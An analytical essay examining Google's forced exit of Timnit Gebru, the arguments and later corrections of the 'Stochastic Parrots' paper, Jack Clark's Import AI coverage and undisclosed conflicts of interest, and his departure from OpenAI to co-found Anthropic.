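Gebru's colleagues answered him on 7 December with data from the review system, which showed that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41% came after it. According to VentureBeat (2020), nearly 30 colleagues had looked at the paper before it went to review. Gebru had told Google's public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing, and in two months they had only asked her for updates. The two-week rule may well have existed, but Google seldom enforced it, so lateness doesn't explain why managers stopped this paper in particular.

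On the second point, Dean cited newer work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. A reporter for MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and counted 128 references (*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). Some were to research on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias, which the authors thought had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

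The published version doesn't show what the draft left out, because the authors kept revising it (two footnotes give access dates in January 2021). It has a lot on how to detect bias and very little on techniques for reducing it, so Dean had a point there, though authors normally fix such gaps in revision. Gebru's colleagues complained that Google had given the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise, with more than a month left before the final text was due. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, the conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit.

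### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared in March 2021. Its author list includes Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" but omits the other three Google employees. Bender (2022) named them in lecture slides, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

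The paper, a survey with no new experiments, examines whether language models had grown too big. In 2019, BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money needed to train large language models. It cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model with neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs to find a good one, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. In the same study, a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and her co-authors thought this was unfair as well as wasteful. For example, rising seas threaten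 the people of the Maldives, but nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi.

A month after Gebru's paper was published, Google researchers corrected the 284-tonne figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size models thousands of times, when it had used small stand-ins. The researchers calculated that this made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, which would bring the emissions down to about 15 tonnes. For Google, with its more efficient hardware and data centres, the true figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than estimated.

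Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* added that some papers had confused the one-time search for a model with training the model it finds, which emits about 1,300 times less. Bender and her co-authors came close to this mistake when they attributed the 284 tonnes to a "training procedure". The design found by the search saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained a single chatbot, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

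So the paper's most striking number was wrong. The authors couldn't have cited the correction, which didn't exist yet, but Google had run the search and could have given them the right figure during the review. The general concern about model size still holds, because the same Google researchers estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted about 552 tonnes.

The next argument was that a huge sample of the web isn't a fair sample of people. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Filters can make things worse. The developers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly about sex, and so also lost pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves.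 GPT-2's data still included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended collecting only as much text as a team can document. Otherwise developers run up "documentation debt", with data too large for anyone to go back and describe. This demanding rule would probably have ruled out GPT-3, with its 570 gigabytes of training data. The strongest reply is that crude training on enormous amounts of data works, as Clark kept saying that autumn. The paper accepted that larger models had improved results, and it didn't show that small, well-documented datasets could match them. It also questioned whether even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up with changes in language. That doubt now looks wrong, since the big developers release new models every few months.

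The title refers to an argument about meaning. Language pairs forms, such as words, with meanings, but a model's training text contains only the forms, so Bender and colleagues concluded that a model cannot learn meaning from it. People who read fluent text automatically imagine a writer who meant something by it, so they supply the meaning themselves. On this view, a language model stitches together forms it has seen "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). As evidence, Bender and colleagues cited studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding and found that the models had been relying on them.

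Their example of the harm was the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook's translation software turned his post, "good morning," into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so the police didn't get the warning that clumsy wording might have given them.

The argument is weak where it moves from what a model is trained on to what it can learn. A model trained only on text may still learn something like a picture of the world if that helps it predict the next word. Clark's issue 227 covered a study that gave an early hint of this. GPT-2's next-word predictions resembled people's, and its internal features helped predict their brain activity. Clark rightly warned readers that this was only a correlation.

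Experiments give better evidence. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside one of the company's models when they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers swapped in the representation of California, it answered Sacramento. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it sells the model, but the paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching together" poorly describes that process. Developers now also train models on images and on whether the models' answers are correct, so the premise that models are trained only on the forms of language no longer holds. Bender has not changed her mind, and in 2025 she published *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, who had sent the Ethical AI team's letter to Pichai.

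The warning about readers is more convincing, because people can trust fluent text too much whether or not the model understands it, and nobody is automatically accountable for its content.

### How the newsletter covered it

Import AI had already touched on companies' influence over AI ethics in October. In issue 219, Clark reported that Access Now, a human rights organisation, was leaving the Partnership on AI, where companies and campaigners discuss the technology's effects. Access Now said it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of its corporate members. Clark thought many of those companies treated it as part of their public relations. He also blamed the lack of effective regulators, which left a voluntary body to work out rules for companies far more powerful than its other members. The partnership could still do useful work that required less from these companies, such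 as the public database of AI failures whose launch van der Merwe reported in issue 226.

Van der Merwe also wrote that issue's report on Gebru, under a headline about Google forcing her out. In the report, he was careful to write that she "alleges" that Google fired her. But he mentioned only her email criticising the review, and left out her email with her conditions and Google's claim that she had resigned, so his readers couldn't have worked out what the two sides disagreed about.

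Clark's opinion was better than his summary. He argued that ethics and safety research needs people who are free to criticise the leading companies, but also people involved in the most advanced work, which increasingly happens inside those companies. He credited the point to Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI. Gebru's career illustrates the problem. Her team had helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service, which would have been very hard to do from outside, but her managers could stop her paper.

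Clark had read an early draft of the paper and thought it useful for more papers to provoke detailed debate about models as important as BERT and GPT-3. He didn't say whether he agreed with the paper, or mention in the item that he worked for OpenAI, which made GPT-3. He was "very much befuddled" that Google had tried to suppress the paper, and had done so in a way that drew so much attention to it. He predicted that the paper would probably be "one of the most widely read AI publications of 2020".

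Bender and colleagues' paper wasn't strictly a 2020 publication, since only drafts circulated that year, but he was almost certainly right about its readership. An undated copy of the publisher's page shows 216,683 downloads and 493 citations, or about 440 downloads per citation, which suggests an audience well beyond the researchers who might cite it. Ranking it would require comparable counts for other papers, but few papers on AI ethics can have come close.

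A week later, in issue 227, Clark wrote that Gebru's exit showed how few companies AI research was concentrated in, which made it harder to study how to govern the technology. The sale of Canada's Element AI, which had raised more than $250 million since 2016, had just made the concentration worse. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought it for reportedly less than $400 million and soon began laying off staff, including the public policy team.

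He was right about concentration, but another company would not have solved Gebru's problem. Element AI's policy team depended on an employer too, and lost its place as soon as the employer changed. Gebru's own proposals were better. She wanted more money for independent research and legal protection for whistleblowers inside companies. She didn't think universities were a simple answer, because she saw the same racism and sexism there.

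By issue 229, on 28 December, Clark had dropped his caution and wrote of "Google firing Timnit Gebru". He was writing about a Reuters investigation, which The Verge summarised in *Google reportedly asked employees to 'strike a positive tone' in research paper* (2020). In June Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics such as race, gender and political ideology. A senior manager had also told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on services like YouTube, to "strike a positive tone". Their draft raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. In the final version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

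Clark angrily called Google's attitude "absurd, patronizing" and wrote three times, twice in capitals, that people are not stupid. He argued that they already know AI has problems because they use it every day. In the same issue he had praised MIRI, which keeps its results private by default, for admitting that some of its research had failed. That praise is consistent with his criticism of Google, because MIRI's readers knew that it was withholding something and Google's didn't. He went beyond his evidence when he wrote that Google seemed to have censored many papers for many months, since he described only the recommendation paper and Gebru's. But Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, soon complained to colleagues that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing mentions of Google's technology.

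### What happened next

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a program to search her own work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended Mitchell on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender. Bengio resigned and went to Apple. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor.

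Google finished its review of Gebru's exit that winter. Dean apologised for not handling it "with more sensitivity" and announced that executives' performance reviews would now depend partly on progress on diversity, which was close to what Gebru had asked for in her message to the mailing list. But a source at Google told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had already started raising money for her own research institute. She opened the Distributed AI Research Institute on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left Google.

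## How and why did Clark leave OpenAI?

Clark left OpenAI a month after Google forced Gebru out. He announced this to the newsletter's readers in a short note on 4 January 2021, without giving a reason.

### From reporter to policy director

Clark studied English literature and creative writing and joined Bloomberg in 2014, according to a profile on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). On 2 August 2016 he told a colleague that he had quit. He planned to spend a few months studying AI, which he thought mattered more than anything else. In the fourth issue of Import AI, Clark announced that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director. He wrote that the job was basically "explaining AI to the world" and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

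By February 2019 Clark was OpenAI's policy director. On the day the company announced GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, he recorded *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He described himself as a translator who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He thought technology companies usually did this badly because they sent a lobbyist or former politician to talk to governments and kept the people who understood the technology at head office, so neither side learnt enough. Clark tried to do both jobs, telling officials where AI might go over the next four or five years.

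GPT-2 was also an experiment in how to publish. OpenAI worried about misuse, such as mass-produced misleading text, so it released only a small version at first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November. Clark compared the announcement to a manufacturer opening its publicity for a new lawnmower by saying that it sometimes drips oil. He knew that journalists thought such risks got too little coverage, and he hoped that a company bringing them the story would improve public discussion. His colleague Miles Brundage pointed out that labs had held back models before. OpenAI's approach was new because it openly gave misuse as the reason.

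OpenAI never released GPT-3 itself. Customers used it through an API, which ran the model on OpenAI's machines and sent back the answers. OpenAI presented this as a safe way to provide access, and it was also the company's first commercial product. Clark's policy work had included the question of what a lab should release, so by late 2020 that work dealt with a question that directly affected his employer's income.

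He did some of his work on measurement outside OpenAI. In 2019 he helped organise a workshop at Stanford where more than a hundred researchers and practitioners discussed how to measure AI. Clark (2020) wrote in issue 222 that he spent several hours a week on the AI Index.

### The order of events

At a staff meeting in December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he set the direction of research with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure publicly on 29 December. It said that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, but didn't name the colleagues.

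On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Clark and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Other commenters added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. LinkedIn profiles suggested that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February.

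Clark wrote in *Import AI 230* that he had left OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. Meanwhile, he would continue his research on AI assessment and work on policy with a range of organisations. He said the 2021 AI Index report would be out shortly. He also wrote that Import AI had always been a personal project and was "going to keep going!"

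The new project was Anthropic, which launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million in funding. Its goal was to build "more reliable, general AI systems", according to its announcement, which is listed in *Bibliography (10)* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. Clark was one of seven co-founders. He had known Amodei since 2015, when Clark tried to interview him at a conference, according to an Entrepreneur article by Clark's former Bloomberg editor.

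Clark gave no hint in the thirteen earlier issues that he would leave. In issue 227, three weeks before he announced that he was leaving to work on something new, he regretted that the sale of Element AI left fewer experiments in "potential AI organizations". That can look like a hint in hindsight, but he was writing about Canada, and he had worried about concentration in the industry for months. He probably knew he was going by the last issues of December, since OpenAI's staff already knew about Amodei's departure, but it is unknown when he decided.

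### Competing explanations

OpenAI gave the first explanation, writing in its notice that the departing group had told the company their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In the same notice, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished the group well and expected to collaborate with them. He also said the company's focus on safety had "never been stronger".

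This was a second-hand account from a company that wanted the split to look friendly. It was also a poor forecast, because Anthropic later sold models that competed directly with OpenAI's. It may still be a fair account of what the group intended in December 2020, a few months after OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3.

Outsiders weren't convinced they knew the whole story. Scene Wiki's *Jack Clark* quotes a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that attributed the exits to "poorly-understood reasons". One commenter on LessWrong took them as a sign that OpenAI was increasing the risks from AI, and another wondered how much alignment research the company had left. Paul Christiano, who led some of that research, announced his departure shortly afterwards, but OpenAI had recently hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment team.

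The people who left didn't all go to the same place. Christiano founded a separate non-profit, and Jacob Jackson, who was also on the forum's list, started his own project. Some of them must have had reasons unrelated to Anthropic, so the timing of an exit is weak evidence of its motive. Even so, one commenter, writing after Anthropic was founded, estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread were working there.

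Amodei's public explanation grew more critical over time. In a warm farewell to OpenAI's staff, he thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work and told them that "we share the same goal" of safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), published after an interview with him that July, reported that he had left to build a more trusted model. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* reported that, in a later interview, he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang he saw no point in arguing with a person whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

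These statements don't quite contradict each other, because two people can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it, or distrust each other. But Amodei had a reason to make each one when he did. In 2020 he was saying goodbye to colleagues, some of whom he might have wanted to hire. By the later interviews he was running a rival company, which gains if people think Altman can't be trusted. A disagreement about direction is the best-supported explanation, since OpenAI hinted at one at the time and Amodei has since confirmed it. The evidence that distrust was already a reason in 2020 is weaker, because it rests on what he said years later.

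All of these reasons come from Amodei or OpenAI. Clark gave none of his own in issue 230, and Amodei's can't be assumed to be his. Clark probably shared some of Amodei's views about direction, since people who found a company together usually agree on a good deal. He may also have left mainly to work with people he liked, or to have more say over policy than he had at OpenAI. His items that autumn don't show which explanation is right. In them, he criticised Google for suppressing research and worried about powerful companies, but he never wrote that OpenAI was careless about safety or too keen on products.

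### What the newsletter disclosed

Clark covered AI companies every week while working for one, and he declared his interests on several occasions. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he warned listeners that he was "incredibly biased" in recommending newsletters because he wrote one. In issue 217, he added a "Disclosure alert" to an item on the State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, because he had given feedback on it. When he advertised a research job at the AI Index in issue 222, he told applicants that they would probably be working with him.

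Clark didn't mention in any of the thirteen issues that he worked for OpenAI, although its models came up repeatedly. In issue 218, van der Merwe advertised jobs on an OpenAI team trying to align GPT-3 with what its users wanted. Neither he nor Clark, who edited the section, told readers that Clark worked there. Issue 222 had a friendly note about someone who had used Jukebox, OpenAI's music model, to extend the Windows 95 start-up sound. In issue 226, Clark was surprised that the developers of a large Chinese language model hadn't studied its biases, and he mentioned OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3 as an example of common Western practice.

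The Gebru coverage in the same issue is the most serious case. Van der Merwe, not Clark, credited Askell there with the point that ethics researchers need both independence and access, but he didn't say that she was Clark's colleague at OpenAI. Clark disclosed that he had read an early draft of Gebru's paper, but he gave GPT-3 as an example of why such papers were useful without saying that his employer had made it.

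Clark had announced his job at OpenAI in the newsletter in 2016, and most regular readers probably knew about it. Someone who followed a link to a single issue might not have, and Clark could easily have added a one-line reminder.

He also called Import AI a personal project. It was, but it was also useful to him as OpenAI's policy director, even if he wrote it at weekends, because it reached people who worked in policy. On the podcast he had recommended that people interested in AI policy write newsletters, partly because this would let them "make friends with the very people you may want to work with". Staff in every legislature he had visited wanted more to read about AI.

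### Did Clark treat OpenAI more gently than Google?

Clark didn't only promote OpenAI. He gave an item about his own company's model the alarming headline "How to poison GPT3", though the item didn't say that anyone had attacked GPT-3 itself. He also praised Google's research as well as criticizing the company. In issue 228, a week before he called Google's attitude "absurd, patronizing", he recommended a study in which Google researchers interviewed 36 experts about making AI fair in India. He praised it as a useful guide for companies and a rare piece of good qualitative research.

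About a dozen of Clark's items that quarter were mainly about Google or its sister companies, and they covered both research and corporate behaviour. None was mainly about OpenAI as a company. Staying quiet about an employer is reasonable for a writer in Clark's position, and better than praising it, but readers can only allow for the omission if they know about it.

In issue 229, Clark likened companies that censor their research to priests who kept knowledge in monasteries because they thought it too dangerous for peasants. He had first used the image in December 2018, two months before OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it might be dangerous. The obvious objection is that the comparison also applied to OpenAI. A good answer is that OpenAI told everyone what it was holding back and why, whereas Google's readers couldn't know that managers had changed a paper. Askell had defended the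 GPT-2 decision in much the same way on the podcast, arguing that people who disagreed could at least see the reasoning. But Clark didn't raise the objection in issue 229, so readers who had forgotten where he worked had little reason to think of it.

The conflict of interest affected Import AI's coverage most clearly in issue 230. Six days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Amodei, the head of its research, was leaving with several colleagues, which was one of the biggest personnel stories in AI that winter. Import AI had reported Gebru's exit from Google as news, along with two opinions about it, but it covered the OpenAI departures in Clark's personal note, which mentioned neither Amodei nor OpenAI's announcement. Clark could hardly have reported on the departures neutrally, but he could have linked to the announcement.

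For the next few months, readers were arguably worse off because they could no longer look up Clark's employer and allow for it, as they could when he worked at OpenAI. He was writing about AI companies while helping to start one that he wasn't ready to discuss.

### Clark and Import AI in 2026

Clark is still at Anthropic, where he became head of public benefit in March 2026, according to YesPress. He was still described by that title in September (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). He leads the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank that had about 30 people when it opened, according to Claw Times. It combines the company's teams for testing models for dangerous abilities, studying AI's effects on society and researching its economics. On 17 October he told economists at the annual meetings of the International Monetary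 Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow, had already arrived. He expected perhaps a billion virtual researchers to join the world's ten million or so human ones.

Import AI is still a weekly newsletter and is now published on Substack. Paying subscribers can comment and get early access to special essays, some of which Clark plans to make free later. Clark states on the newsletter's "about" page that he co-founded Anthropic and used to be OpenAI's policy director, which he did not state in the 2020 issues.

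Even so, his wording isn't quite neutral. He calls Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI "an AI deployment company", although OpenAI calls itself a research and deployment company. The contrast resembles the one OpenAI drew in December 2020 between research and products. It may reflect how Clark sees the split now, but it can't establish what he thought when he left.

Clark's financial interest has also grown. His former editor wasn't sure whether Clark had ever received shares in OpenAI. In September 2026 Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion, presumably almost all of it in Anthropic. YesPress reports that he has pledged 80% of his wealth to charity.
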